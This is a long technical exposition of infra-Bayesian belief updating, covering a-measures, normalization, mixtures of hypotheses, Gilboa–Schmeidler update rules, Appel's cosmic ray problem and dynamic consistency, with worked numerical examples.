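| After dividing by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Saying "tails" is now worth 0 + 0.5 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.5. Saying "heads" is worth 1 + 0.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0. Full conditioning would have left both environments with weight 1 and offset 0, so both answers would have had a worst case of 0. The infra-Bayesian update differs only in the offset of 0.5 on COPY, which breaks the tie in favor of "tails".

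Both steps apply the same two numbers to every member of the set. They therefore shift and scale every option's worst-case value in the same way and preserve the ranking of options, whereas full conditioning can reverse it. An agent that only needs to choose between options could skip normalization, but the unnormalized values would shrink with every observation.

The normalized weights can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. In the example with p and q, E(0) is 0.25 and E(1) is 0.505, so the agent divides by their difference, 0.255. The distribution p gets a weight of about 1.96 and an offset of 0, and q gets a weight of about 0.04 and an offset of about 0.96. The worst-case value of a sure payoff of 1 is still exactly 1, because q gives the worst case and its weight and offset add up to 1.

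An ordinary set of probability distributions also cannot, in general, replace the result of the update. Under any credal set, halving every payoff halves the worst-case value. After heads in the coin problem, a payoff of 1 in REVERSE HEADS and 0 in COPY has a worst-case value of 0.5, which comes from COPY's offset. Halving these payoffs to 0.5 and 0 leaves the worst-case value at 0.5, so no credal set can represent the result. The agent began with a crisp infradistribution, meaning one that can be written as a credal set, and a single update produced one that is not crisp.

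### The rule for expectation functions

For choosing between options, all that matters about a set of a-measures is the worst-case value it gives to each payoff function. Let h be the function that returns this value, so that h(f) is the smallest m(f) + b in the set. The whole update then fits in one line:

(h | g, L)(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

Here (h | g, L) is the agent's expectation function after it observes the event L, with g as the payoff outside L. To value a continuation f, the agent uses its prior expectation function h to evaluate the payoff that equals f on L and g outside L. It then subtracts the value under h of earning 0 on L, and divides by the difference between the values under h of earning 1 on L and earning 0 on L, with g still the payoff outside L in each case.

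This agrees with the rule for a-measures. For each member of the set, m(Lf) + b + m((1 − L)g) = m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b. Taking the minimum of both sides over the set shows that the raw update gives f the worst-case value h(Lf + (1 − L)g). Setting f to the constant 0 gives E(0) = h((1 − L)g), and setting it to the constant 1 gives E(1) = h(L + (1 − L)g). Normalization subtracts E(0) from every value and divides by E(1) − E(0), which produces the formula. In the coin problem, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5 for "tails" and (0.25 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0 for "heads", as before.

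Two different sets of a-measures can have the same expectation function, in which case they lead to the same choices. To treat such sets as a single hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy use a duality theorem from convex analysis that matches each expectation function with one standard set. Their method also uses signed measures, which can give some states negative weight. These appear only in intermediate steps, and the examples here do not require them.

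In both forms of the rule, L can also take values between 0 and 1. It can be a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observation in each state. Suppose the agent cannot see the coin but hears a report of "heads" from someone who is right nine times in ten. Then L is 0.9 on the heads states and 0.1 on the tails states. COPY keeps weights of 0.45 and 0.05, and the remaining weight goes into its offset, valued at what the plan would have earned after a report of "tails". This is the sharp rule applied to a larger set of states, in which each state also includes the report. Likelihood functions also help when there are infinitely many states, because the theory is built on continuous payoff functions and a sharp cut between states usually breaks continuity.

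### One distribution, and evidence in stages

If the agent's belief is a single probability distribution p, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Expected values under one distribution add up, so

p(Lf + (1 − L)g) = p(Lf) + p((1 − L)g).

The second term in the numerator of the update formula cancels, leaving p(Lf). The denominator is the same expression with f equal to 1 everywhere, so it reduces to p(L). The updated value is therefore p(Lf)/p(L), the conditional expectation of f, which does not depend on g.

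The offset cancels in the example of the walker with the free newspaper. After a rain forecast, the raw update leaves a weight of 0.6 and an offset of 6.8, the value of the plan on days with a dry forecast. Taking the waterproof is worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 6.8 = 13.7, and going without is worth 0.6 × 9.5 + 6.8 = 12.5. There is only one a-measure, so subtracting the smallest offset removes the entire offset, and dividing by 0.6 gives back 11.5 and 9.5. When a set has several a-measures, the subtraction removes only the part of the offset that they all share. The remaining offsets show how much more the plan is worth under some a-measures than others in the cases that did not occur, and full conditioning lacks this information.

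A Bayesian in the coin problem needs no offset for the same reason. Suppose it gives COPY a probability of w. Before the toss, it prefers matching the coin to always saying "tails" exactly when w is above 1/2. After heads, saying "heads" is worth w and saying "tails" is worth 1 − w, so it prefers "heads" under the same condition. At w = 1/2, the Bayesian is indifferent both before and after the toss, while the agent that uses full conditioning is indifferent only after it.

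Evidence often arrives in stages. Suppose the agent first observes L and later observes K, which may be another event or another likelihood function, and uses the same off-event payoff g both times. After both observations, the value of f depends on what the original belief says about the payoff

L(Kf + (1 − K)g) + (1 − L)g = LKf + (1 − LK)g.

The right-hand side is the payoff for a single update on the product LK. For sharp events, LK equals 1 exactly where both occur. Two successive updates therefore have the same effect as one update on everything the agent has learned, and their order does not matter. Normalizing between updates does not change the result either, because the final normalization removes any earlier shift and stretch.

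Maximum-likelihood updating failed this test in the earlier example where B was an event inside A. There, A had probability 0.9 under p and 0.8 under q, while B had probability 0.1 under p and 0.7 under q. Suppose now that the agent receives 0.5 whenever B does not occur.

| | Weight, p | Offset, p | Weight, q | Offset, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| After then learning B | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
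| After learning B directly | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The last two rows agree because the offsets accumulate and no distribution leaves the set. If the agent uses a different off-event payoff at each stage, the two updates are still equivalent to a single update. For sharp events, the off-event payoff of that single update equals the first stage's payoff where the first event failed, and the second stage's payoff where the first event occurred but the second failed.

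### The value at stake

The denominator of the update formula does the work that the probability of the evidence does in Bayes' rule. Call it S:

S = h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g).

The first term is the worst-case value of a plan that earns the maximum of 1 everywhere in L and g outside it. The second is the worst-case value of a plan that earns 0 in L and g outside it. S is therefore the most that outcomes in L can change the agent's worst-case value.

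For a single distribution, S is simply p(L). For a credal set it depends on g as well. When the off-event payoff is the same number c everywhere, the first term is c + (1 − c) times the lower probability of L, and the second is c times 1 minus the upper probability. Their difference is

S = (1 − c) × (lower probability of L) + c × (upper probability of L).

In the example with p and q, the event's probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.5 and c is 0.5, so S is 0.255, halfway between the two bounds. The more the agent would have earned if the event had not happened, the closer S is to the upper probability.

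If S is 0, the agent cannot normalize, because it would have to divide by 0, as in Bayes' rule for an event of probability 0. With a set of a-measures, S is 0 exactly when, after the raw update, some member has no weight left on the event and has the lowest offset in the set. That member gives every continuation the same value, and no other member gives any continuation a lower value, so the worst-case value is the same whatever the agent does.

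Suppose the earlier coin, which is either fair or two-headed, lands tails on the first toss, and the agent would have received nothing after heads. Both offsets are then 0. The fair coin has a weight of 0.5 and the two-headed coin has a weight of 0, so every bet on the second toss is worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. It had no reason to prefer one before the first toss either, because every plan would have earned 0 if the coin were two-headed.

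Now suppose the agent would have received 0.6 after heads. The fair coin then has an offset of 0.3 and the two-headed coin an offset of 0.6, and S is 0.3. Under the fair coin, a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a sure payoff of 0.4 is worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Both are worth 0.6 under the two-headed coin, so the fair coin is the worst case and the agent prefers the bet. The rule gives one answer here without a special convention for refuted distributions, whereas Walley's equation left the price of this bet undetermined.

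The update can leave the agent indifferent between two options even when one is clearly better. After tails, it is indifferent between a sure 0.7 and a sure 0.9, because a plan with either payoff is worth more than 0.6 under the fair coin, and the two-headed coin caps the worst case at 0.6. That coin still affects the choice even though the evidence has ruled it out. The indifference comes from maximin choice, which ranked the two plans equally from the start because each guaranteed exactly 0.6. The update preserves the ranking of plans, including ties. The agent could avoid the loss by breaking ties in favour of an option that is never worse and sometimes better, but it would have to add that rule to maximin.

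### A prior over several hypotheses

So far the agent has had no weights at all. It can also be uncertain in both ways at once, with a probability for each of several hypotheses, where each hypothesis is itself a set of distributions. Aryal and colleagues distinguish a classical mixture of hypotheses, which has weights, from a Knightian mixture, which is the union of the sets and has none. With a classical mixture the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across them. If hypothesis i has a prior weight wᵢ and an expectation function hᵢ, the agent's overall expectation function is the weighted sum

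h(f) = w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + …

Let Sᵢ be the value at stake in L under hypothesis i. The theorem on priors states that the agent can update each hypothesis separately and then mix the results with new weights proportional to wᵢ × Sᵢ:

(h | g, L)(f) = [w₁S₁(h₁ | g, L)(f) + w₂S₂(h₂ | g, L)(f) + …] / [w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …].

The proof takes two lines. For each hypothesis, the update formula rearranges to

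hᵢ(Lf + (1 − L)g) − hᵢ((1 − L)g) = Sᵢ × (hᵢ | g, L)(f).

Multiplying by wᵢ and summing over all hypotheses gives the numerator of the update formula for h, and the same sum with f = 1 gives the denominator. When every hypothesis is a single distribution, Sᵢ is the probability that hypothesis i assigned to the evidence, and the theorem reduces to Bayes' theorem. Aryal and colleagues use this case to check their software.

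Suppose the first hypothesis is the original coin problem, with no weights on COPY and REVERSE HEADS. Under the second, matching the coin always pays 1, as in COPY, but the coin lands heads with probability 0.1. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2, and the agent plans to say "tails" on tails. If the coin lands heads, the value at stake is 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, so their new weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

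| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Plan: always "tails" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Plan: match the coin | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Weight after heads | 5/6 | 1/6 | |
| Say "tails" after heads | 0.5 | 0 | 5/12, or about 0.42 |
| Say "heads" after heads | 0 | 1 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |

The agent prefers "tails" both before and after the toss. The advantage of "tails" is 0.075 before the toss and 0.25 after it. The first number is 0.3 times the second, and 0.3 is the overall value at stake. If the prior weight on the second hypothesis were more than about 0.71, the agent would have planned to match the coin and would now say "heads".

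A hypothesis with nothing at stake gets a new weight of 0. Suppose the agent gives a prior weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the coin is either fair or two-headed, without assigning probabilities to those two possibilities, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it is fair. As before, the first toss lands tails, and heads would have paid nothing. The value at stake is 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so all the weight moves to the second. The agent then bets as if it were certain that the coin is fair. With the first hypothesis alone, the update would have failed. A broad prior keeps the agent from losing all its preferences, as long as something is at stake under at least one hypothesis.

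The larger hypothesis in this example also contained the fair coin, but it lost its weight because its worst case did not depend on anything the agent might do after tails. The shift in weight therefore does not measure how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence, and it would be a mistake to read the new weights as Bayesian degrees of belief in each hypothesis.

A hypothesis can keep its weight after an update and still have no influence on the agent's choice. Suppose that, in the coin problem, the agent also considers an environment that always pays 0, whatever the coin shows or the agent says. If this environment is a separate hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/2, it keeps that weight after heads, because it gave heads a probability of 1/2 and so has a value at stake of 0.5. But it adds 0 to the value of both words, so the agent still says "tails". If the agent instead puts the environment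 into its Knightian set beside COPY and REVERSE HEADS, all four policies have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent has no preference between them before or after the toss. Whether such an environment leaves the agent indifferent therefore depends on whether the agent can give it a probability, and the update rule does not change that.

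## Which payoff to assume outside the observed event

The update formula takes the off-event payoff g as an input. In the examples so far, g was what the agent's own plan would have earned, but the formula works with any payoff function. The choice of g makes no difference with a single distribution, because g cancels, but with a set it helps determine which distribution is the worst case. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same evidence can therefore rank their options differently if they assume different payoffs outside the event.

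### The urn under both payoffs for yellow

Before learning that the marble is not yellow, the agent facing Ellsberg's urn plans to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on blue if yellow pays 1. Full conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating each make the agent abandon one of these plans. The infra-Bayesian update preserves both because it sets g, the payoff assumed outside the observed event, to the payoff on yellow.

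Only the two extreme compositions need checking. If the urn has no blue marbles, updating keeps the weight of 1/3 on red and removes the weight of 2/3 on yellow. The offset is then 2/3 if yellow pays 1, and 0 if yellow pays 0. If the urn has no yellow marbles, updating keeps 1/3 on red and 2/3 on blue, and the offset is 0 whether yellow pays 1 or 0. The table includes the earlier hedge, which pays 0.6 on red or blue.

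| Yellow pays | Option | No blue marbles | No yellow marbles | Worst case | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | blue | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | hedge | 0.2 + 2/3, or about 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | blue | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | hedge | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The agent bets on blue in the first version and on red in the second, as planned, and does not switch to the hedge in either. Before normalization, the worst-case values equal those the plans had at the start.

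When yellow pays 0, normalization multiplies everything by 3, because a sure payoff of 1 after the event is worth only 1/3 in the urn with no blue marbles. A normalized value of 1 for red means that betting on red is as good as a sure payoff of 1 in the worst case, not that the agent is certain of red. The two are equally good because a marble from the urn with no blue marbles must be red if it is not yellow.

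If the agent assumes that yellow pays c, where c is between 0 and 1, the normalized values are 1/(1 + 2c) for red and 2c/(1 + 2c) for blue. The agent prefers red if c is below one half and blue if it is above. An agent that always assumed the same c, whatever yellow really paid, would make the same choice in both versions and so break at least one of its plans. If it assumed exactly one half, it would break both, because the hedge would be worth 0.8 and each colour only 0.5.

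### Assuming the worst or the best

An agent that wants to fix g once and for all has two obvious candidates, the constants 0 and 1. Appel compares them on a set of two distributions, a poor predictor that gave the observed event a probability of 0.2 and a good predictor that gave it 0.8.

With g = 0, the raw update gives the poor predictor a weight of 0.2 and the good predictor a weight of 0.8, with no offsets. The poor predictor then usually supplies the minimum because its weight is smaller, as in the earlier example with p and q. With g = 1, the weights are the same, but the poor predictor gets an offset of 0.8 and the good predictor an offset of 0.2. The poor predictor's value is now at least 0.8 whatever the agent does, so the good predictor usually supplies the minimum.

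Suppose that, once the event has occurred, option A has an expected value of 0.9 under the poor predictor and 0.3 under the good one, and option B has 0.3 and 0.8 respectively.

| | Raw values of A | Raw values of B | Normalized value of A | Normalized value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.18 and 0.24 | 0.06 and 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| g = 1 | 0.98 and 0.44 | 0.86 and 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The agent chooses A if it assumes a payoff of 0 outside the event and B if it assumes a payoff of 1. The poor predictor alone gives the normalized values in the g = 0 row, and the good predictor alone gives those in the g = 1 row. Full conditioning values both options at 0.3. For g between 0 and 1, the agent switches from A to B when g passes 0.3.

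Under g = 0, a distribution gains influence by having predicted badly. This is sensible if the agent really would have earned nothing outside the event, as in the urn with yellow paying 0. The whole plan then earns little under a distribution that makes the event unlikely, so a maximin agent has reason to guard against that distribution. Appel regards the behaviour as plainly undesirable. It is undesirable as a general policy, because assuming 0 is wrong when the plan would have earned something else.

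*Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) works out both extremes for a class of beliefs that makes the contrast larger. For example, an agent puts weight 0.9 on a distribution π and treats the remaining 0.1 as completely unknown, so its set of distributions contains every mixture 0.9π + 0.1q, where q is any distribution. The agent then observes an event to which π gave probability 0.01.

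With g = 0, the worst q puts all its weight outside the event, where the payoff is 0 whichever option the agent takes. The unknown part therefore has no effect on the comparison, and the agent values each option f at π(f | A), as if it had never doubted π. With g = 1, outcomes outside the event are the best possible, so the worst q puts all its weight on the state inside the event where f pays least. The value of f is then

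[0.009 × π(f | A) + 0.1 × (the lowest payoff of f in A)] / 0.109.

This puts about 8 percent of the weight on π and 92 percent on the lowest payoff. A gamble with an expected value of 0.9 under π and a lowest payoff of 0 is worth 0.9 under the first update and about 0.07 under the second. For this set, full conditioning gives the same value as g = 1.

*Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree* (Zimper, 2007) uses the same class of beliefs to model people who interpret news differently. If one person assumes the worst payoff outside the event and another assumes the best, they can start with the same beliefs, receive the same information, and still end up disagreeing, even when each is fully aware of what the other believes.

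If payoffs can be any real number, g can be a large constant N. In Appel's case, N = 100 gives the poor predictor an offset of 80 and the good one an offset of 20. Options with payoffs between 0 and 1 can't overcome that difference of 60, so only the good predictor matters, as under maximum-likelihood updating. If g is infinite, any distribution that put some weight outside the event has an infinite value and drops out of the minimum, so only distributions that gave the event probability 1 remain. Neither of Appel's two distributions did, so the set would be empty. By convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so every option would have the same value.

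### Gilboa and Schmeidler's family of updates

Economists had a version of the rule long before 2020. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, define updates on an agent's preferences over payoff functions, and Zimper and Pires both set out the construction. Each update in the family fixes a payoff function g. After an event, the agent prefers f to f′ if and only if, beforehand, it preferred a plan paying f inside the event and g outside to a plan paying f′ inside and g outside. For a maximin agent with expectation function h, this means comparing

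h(Lf + (1 − L)g) with h(Lf′ + (1 − L)g).

These are the two numbers that the infra-Bayesian raw update compares.

Gilboa and Schmeidler concentrate on beliefs represented by a non-additive probability, which is a function that assigns every event a number from 0 to 1. It never gives a larger event a smaller number, but the numbers for separate events need not add up to the number for their union. The lower probabilities of a credal set are an example. An agent with such a belief values a payoff function by its Choquet integral, which starts from the lowest payoff and adds each increase to the next payoff level, multiplied by the number the belief assigns to getting at least that level.

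According to Zimper, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that an agent with such preferences still has preferences of this type after every event if and only if g pays the best possible prize on some event and the worst possible prize everywhere else. In the two simplest cases, g pays the worst prize everywhere or the best prize everywhere. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the worst-prize update optimistic, because an agent that assumes things would otherwise have gone as badly as possible behaves as if it were happy about the news. They call the best-prize update pessimistic, because the agent behaves as if the news had deprived it of the best prize. Pires notes that Gilboa had already used the worst-prize update in 1989.

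For a bet that pays 1 on an event B inside A, the infra-Bayesian formula turns into a ratio of lower probabilities in both cases. With g = 0 it is

(lower probability of B) / (lower probability of A),

and with g = 1 it is

[(lower probability of "B or not A") − (lower probability of "not A")] / [1 − (lower probability of "not A")].

Eichberger and colleagues call the first formula the optimistic rule and the second the Dempster–Shafer rule, which is Dempster's rule, given earlier as a ratio of upper probabilities. In the urn example, the first formula gives 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the second gives 1/3 and 2/3. These are the normalized values in the table above.

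### When the best prize gives maximum likelihood

The values 1/3 and 2/3 are also what maximum-likelihood updating gives for the urn. In general, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the best-prize update coincides with maximum-likelihood updating for agents that both theories can describe, meaning agents that maximize a worst-case expected value over a set and also a Choquet integral. Hanany and Klibanoff express the condition in terms of the set, which must be the core of a convex capacity ("capacity" is another word for a non-additive probability). This imposes two requirements:

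- For any events A and B, the lower probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least as much as the lower probabilities of A and B.
- The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least its lower probability.

The two rules can disagree if a set fails only the second requirement. One example applies Appel's two predictors to three states, with the first two inside the event and the third outside it. The poor predictor's probabilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and the good predictor's are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The agent chooses between option C, with payoffs of 0 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, and option D, with payoffs of 1 and 0.8.

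Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the good predictor, values C at 0.9 and D at 0.8, and chooses C. Under the best-prize update, C has a raw value of 0.8 with the poor predictor and 0.92 with the good one, while D has raw values of 1 and 0.84. After normalization, C is worth 0.75 and D is worth 0.8, so the agent chooses D. The poor predictor still affects this choice because it leaves only one state possible inside the event, and C's payoff in that state is 0.

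The lower probabilities of this set meet the first requirement. But the distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also satisfies all these lower bounds, and it is not a mixture of the two predictors. If the agent adds every distribution that satisfies the bounds to its set, C is worth 0.675 and D is worth 0.8 under both rules.

The agreement holds because a single distribution in the core of a convex capacity can attain the lower probabilities of a chain of nested events at once. When the states outside A pay the best prize, the smallest event in the chain is "not A". The worst-case distribution for f can therefore be one that gives "not A" the lowest possible probability, and so gives A the highest.

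Maximum-likelihood updating thus in effect assumes, whatever the plan, that the agent would have won the best prize had the event not occurred. In the urn example, the agent therefore keeps to its plan when yellow pays 1 but abandons it when yellow pays 0. Dow and Werlang (1992) raised this objection in *The Ex-Ante Non-Optimality of the Dempster-Schafer Updating Rule for Ambiguous Beliefs*, responding to Gilboa and Schmeidler's work before its journal version appeared.

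### What the a-measure form adds

Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler's article already contained the correct update rule. Kosoy says that they treat beliefs as orderings of actions and use neither a-measures nor expectation functions, but that the result is equivalent. Kosoy considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, but maintains that the new formulation of the update has some advantages.

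One advantage shows up when g lies strictly between the worst prize and the best, as the payoff of a real plan usually does. Suppose yellow pays 0.5 in the urn. After "not yellow" and normalization, the agent holds these two extreme a-measures:

| | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blue marbles | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| No yellow marbles | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

A bet that pays 1 on blue is worth 1/2, because the urn with no blue marbles caps it at that value. A bet that pays only 0.5 on blue is also worth 1/2. Under a Choquet integral or a worst case over a set of distributions, halving the payoff would halve the value. The updated belief therefore fits neither of these older forms, although the original belief fit both, as one would expect from the result that Zimper reports. Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition still orders the options correctly, but only by going back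 to the original preferences. The a-measures store that ordering compactly, and the agent can update them again or mix them with other hypotheses.

The equivalence holds for a given g, and how an agent chooses g matters as much as the formula. Pires points out that Gilboa and Schmeidler require consequentialism, meaning that an updated preference depends only on outcomes inside the event. Fixing g in advance meets this requirement, because the same g replaces whatever either plan would have paid outside the event. An infra-Bayesian agent instead sets g to what its plan pays outside the event, so it uses a different member of the family for each plan. It can therefore keep both plans for the urn, but it gives up consequentialism and its belief depends on payoffs.

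### Observations and actions

When an agent updates on an observation, dynamic consistency requires g to be the plan's payoff. But an agent may also need to update on its own action. Appel considers beliefs about complete histories of the world, which include the agent's behaviour. Such a belief doesn't take the agent's action as a separate input, so the agent evaluates going left by updating on the event that it goes left. It does the same for going right and compares the results.

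Let u be the payoff of each history. Using the plan's payoff as g makes the comparison useless, because every action then has the same value, h(Lu + (1 − L)u) = h(u). Setting g = 0 is no better, because an action then has value 0 whenever some distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to the agent doing something else.

Appel therefore uses g = 1. If a distribution gives an action probability q, and the expected payoff given the action is x, the raw update values the action at

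qx + (1 − q) = 1 − q(1 − x).

This value can be low only if q is high. Taking the minimum over the set therefore tends to select distributions under which the agent probably takes the action, which are the ones that describe the action's consequences. Distributions under which the agent does something else give values near 1, so they rarely attain the minimum.

The raw update with g = 1 also has a logical reading. Appel proves that it is the same as leaving every history that fits the event unchanged and sending every other history to a contradiction, an impossible outcome that has a value of 1 under any payoff function. When payoffs have no upper limit, a contradiction has infinite value, which gives the infinite g described above. Appel's reason for treating the two kinds of update differently is that, after deciding, an agent stops caring about what would have happened if it had decided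 otherwise, but still cares about how its policy would have fared if the coin had landed the other way.

Both kinds of update can apply at once. When an agent evaluates a policy after an observation, each history that fits the policy counts at its actual payoff, and it goes into the offset if it doesn't fit the observation. Histories that contradict the policy count as 1.

The agent has to compare actions by their unnormalized values. Each action is a separate event with its own value at stake, so normalizing each result separately would make the numbers incomparable.

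### The cosmic ray problem

An agent can go left for a payoff of 0.4 or right for a payoff of 0.5. A cosmic ray may strike its hardware and flip its decision. The strike would also corrupt the agent's later decisions, so the payoff would then be 0. The agent assigns probability 0.999 to going left and believes that if it goes right, a cosmic ray will almost certainly be the cause.

The problem is a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it. Because the agent believes it never goes right on purpose, going right would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so it goes left. Going left then confirms the belief, even if going right would have been safe.

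Appel encodes the problem in three ways, using four possible outcomes: left or right, each with or without a ray.

| Encoding | Going left | Going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left 0.999, right by ray 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two distributions: left for certain; right by ray for certain | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Two distributions: left 0.999, right by ray 0.001; right 0.999, left by ray 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

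In the first encoding, the update on going left gives 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and the update on going right gives 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999. The agent goes right, so the belief that it never goes right can no longer be self-confirming. But the 0.999 comes from the histories in which the agent goes left, which all count as 1, and what happens on the right barely affects it. If going right were a disaster even without a ray, the value would still be 0.999. An agent with beliefs of this form would take any action that it was confident of not taking, and Appel gives launching nuclear weapons as an example of what it could do.

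Even with a single distribution, g matters here. It cancels in Bayes' rule because normalization removes it. If the agent normalized each update separately, going left would be worth 0.4 and going right 0, and the agent would return to the evidential answer.

Appel's remedy is to assign no probability to the agent's choice of action. For each action, the set should contain at least one distribution under which the agent is likely to take it. In the second encoding, going left is worth 0.4 under the first distribution and 1 under the second, so its worst case is 0.4. Going right is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore goes left, which is correct because in this encoding the agent is free to go right, but doing so causes the cosmic ray.

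In the third encoding, the agent can intend either direction, and a ray flips its intention with probability 0.001. Going left is worth 0.4006 under the first distribution and 0.999 under the second. Going right is worth 0.999 under the first and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 under the second. The agent goes right because that has the better worst case. This is the right choice, because rays are rare whichever direction it chooses. With g = 0, both directions would have a worst case of 0 in the second and third encodings, and the agent would have no preference.

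Appel justifies Knightian uncertainty about one's own action by comparing the agent to an adversary with more computing power than the agent's beliefs have. The part of the agent that decides can read the predicting part's conclusion, compute a little further and then do something else, whatever probability the predicting part assigned to the action.

Even with a suitable set, the result depends on which event counts as the action. In the third encoding, the agent updates on the direction it ends up going, so a flipped decision falls outside that event and counts as 1. This adds 0.001 to the value of both directions, which doesn't change the choice. But suppose rays flip 30 percent of intentions to go right. Intending to go right then earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, less than the 0.3996 from intending to go left. Updating on going right, however, gives 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, against 0.4006 for going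 left, so the agent chooses right. If each history also records the intention, the agent can update on the intention instead. A flipped decision then falls inside the event and counts at its real payoff of 0, so the two intentions are worth 0.35 and 0.3996, and the agent chooses left.

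## What the consistency guarantee covers

Aryal and colleagues describe the infra-Bayesian update as a dynamically consistent analogue of Bayesian conditioning. This holds when the agent updates on something it has observed, rather than on its own action, and sets g to the utility its plan yields outside the event. The proof is one rearrangement of the update formula.

Write V(f) for the prior value of a plan that pays f inside the event and g outside it, so that V(f) = h(Lf + (1 − L)g). The update subtracts V(0) from this and divides by S, the value at stake. Turned round, that gives

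V(f) = V(0) + S × (h | g, L)(f).

Neither V(0) nor S depends on f. For any two continuations f and f′, therefore,

V(f) − V(f′) = S × [(h | g, L)(f) − (h | g, L)(f′)].

If S is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the agent ranks the continuations after the event the same way it ranked the whole plans before the event, including ties.

If S is 0, the agent cannot normalize, but this does no harm because every continuation gives the plan the same value.

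The rearrangement would work for any way of valuing payoff functions, not only when h is a minimum over a set, because the rule defines the value of a continuation in terms of the prior value of the whole plan. Consistency is therefore nearly true by definition. It is harder to store the result compactly in a belief.

Under expected utility, dynamic consistency comes "for free" with Bayes' rule, as Hanany and Klibanoff put it. The infra-Bayesian guarantee covers only plans that yield g outside the event.

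### Policies and histories

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a later post in the 2020 series, extends the result to agents that act many times and whose observations can depend on their earlier actions. A history is a record of the agent's actions and observations. A belief function assigns to every policy a set of a-measures over the histories that the policy could produce. To update on a finite history, the agent fixes what its policy does everywhere except after that history, and uses its own utility function as g.

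The dynamic consistency theorem applies to any policy and any replacement for the part that comes after the history. If the updated belief ranks the replacement above the original continuation, the prior belief ranks the altered policy above the original policy. The same holds for "below" and "equal to". Because one of these three rankings must hold, each implication also holds in reverse.

The identity behind the theorem has the same form as before. V(0) becomes the lowest value the policy could have if everything after the history had utility 0. S becomes the difference between that value and the highest value any continuation could have if everything after the history had utility 1. *Proofs section 2 3 updates decision theory* treats the case S = 0 separately and shows that the choice of continuation again makes no difference.

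The theorem needs several conditions:

- The agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, follows a deterministic policy and remembers its history. A driver who cannot tell whether they have already passed an exit falls outside the theorem.
- The rest of the policy is fully specified, and it can lead to the history in question.
- Each policy's set is non-empty, closed and convex, and a single bound limits the weights and offsets that matter across all policies. Beliefs about the early part of a policy also have to fit the beliefs about the full policies that extend it.
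- Changing the policy in the distant future has little effect on what happens now. A predictor may reward the agent for what it will do over the next hundred rounds, but not for what it will do for ever.
- Normalization uses the same two numbers for every policy.

Appel later found the post somewhat embarrassing because it used so much machinery, but still thought its basic results, including dynamic consistency, held up. Later work in the series rebuilt the framework more simply. Gelb's version, in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, replaces a-measures with measures whose total weight is at most 1, where any missing weight represents the probability of a contradiction.

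### How a poor plan survives

The theorem compares continuations while the rest of the policy stays as it is. It gives no assurance that the rest of the policy is any good. The coin problem with COPY and REVERSE HEADS shows the difference. These are the worst-case values of its four policies:

| | Says "heads" after tails | Says "tails" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Says "heads" after heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
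| Says "tails" after heads | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agent plans always to say "heads". If the coin lands heads, keeping to the plan is worth 0.25 and switching is worth 0. If the coin lands tails, both words are worth 0.25. The agent has no reason to switch in either case, even though always saying "tails" would be worth 0.5. To adopt that better plan, it would have to change both words, but after each update it chooses only one.

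A small change to the problem removes the tie after tails, and with it the agent's possible way out. Let REVERSE HEADS pay 0.6 instead of 0.5 for saying "heads" when the coin lands tails. Always saying "heads" is then worth 0.3. Changing only the word after tails lowers this to 0.25, and changing only the word after heads lowers it to 0. The agent now strictly prefers to keep its plan whichever way the coin lands, even though always saying "tails" is still worth 0.5.

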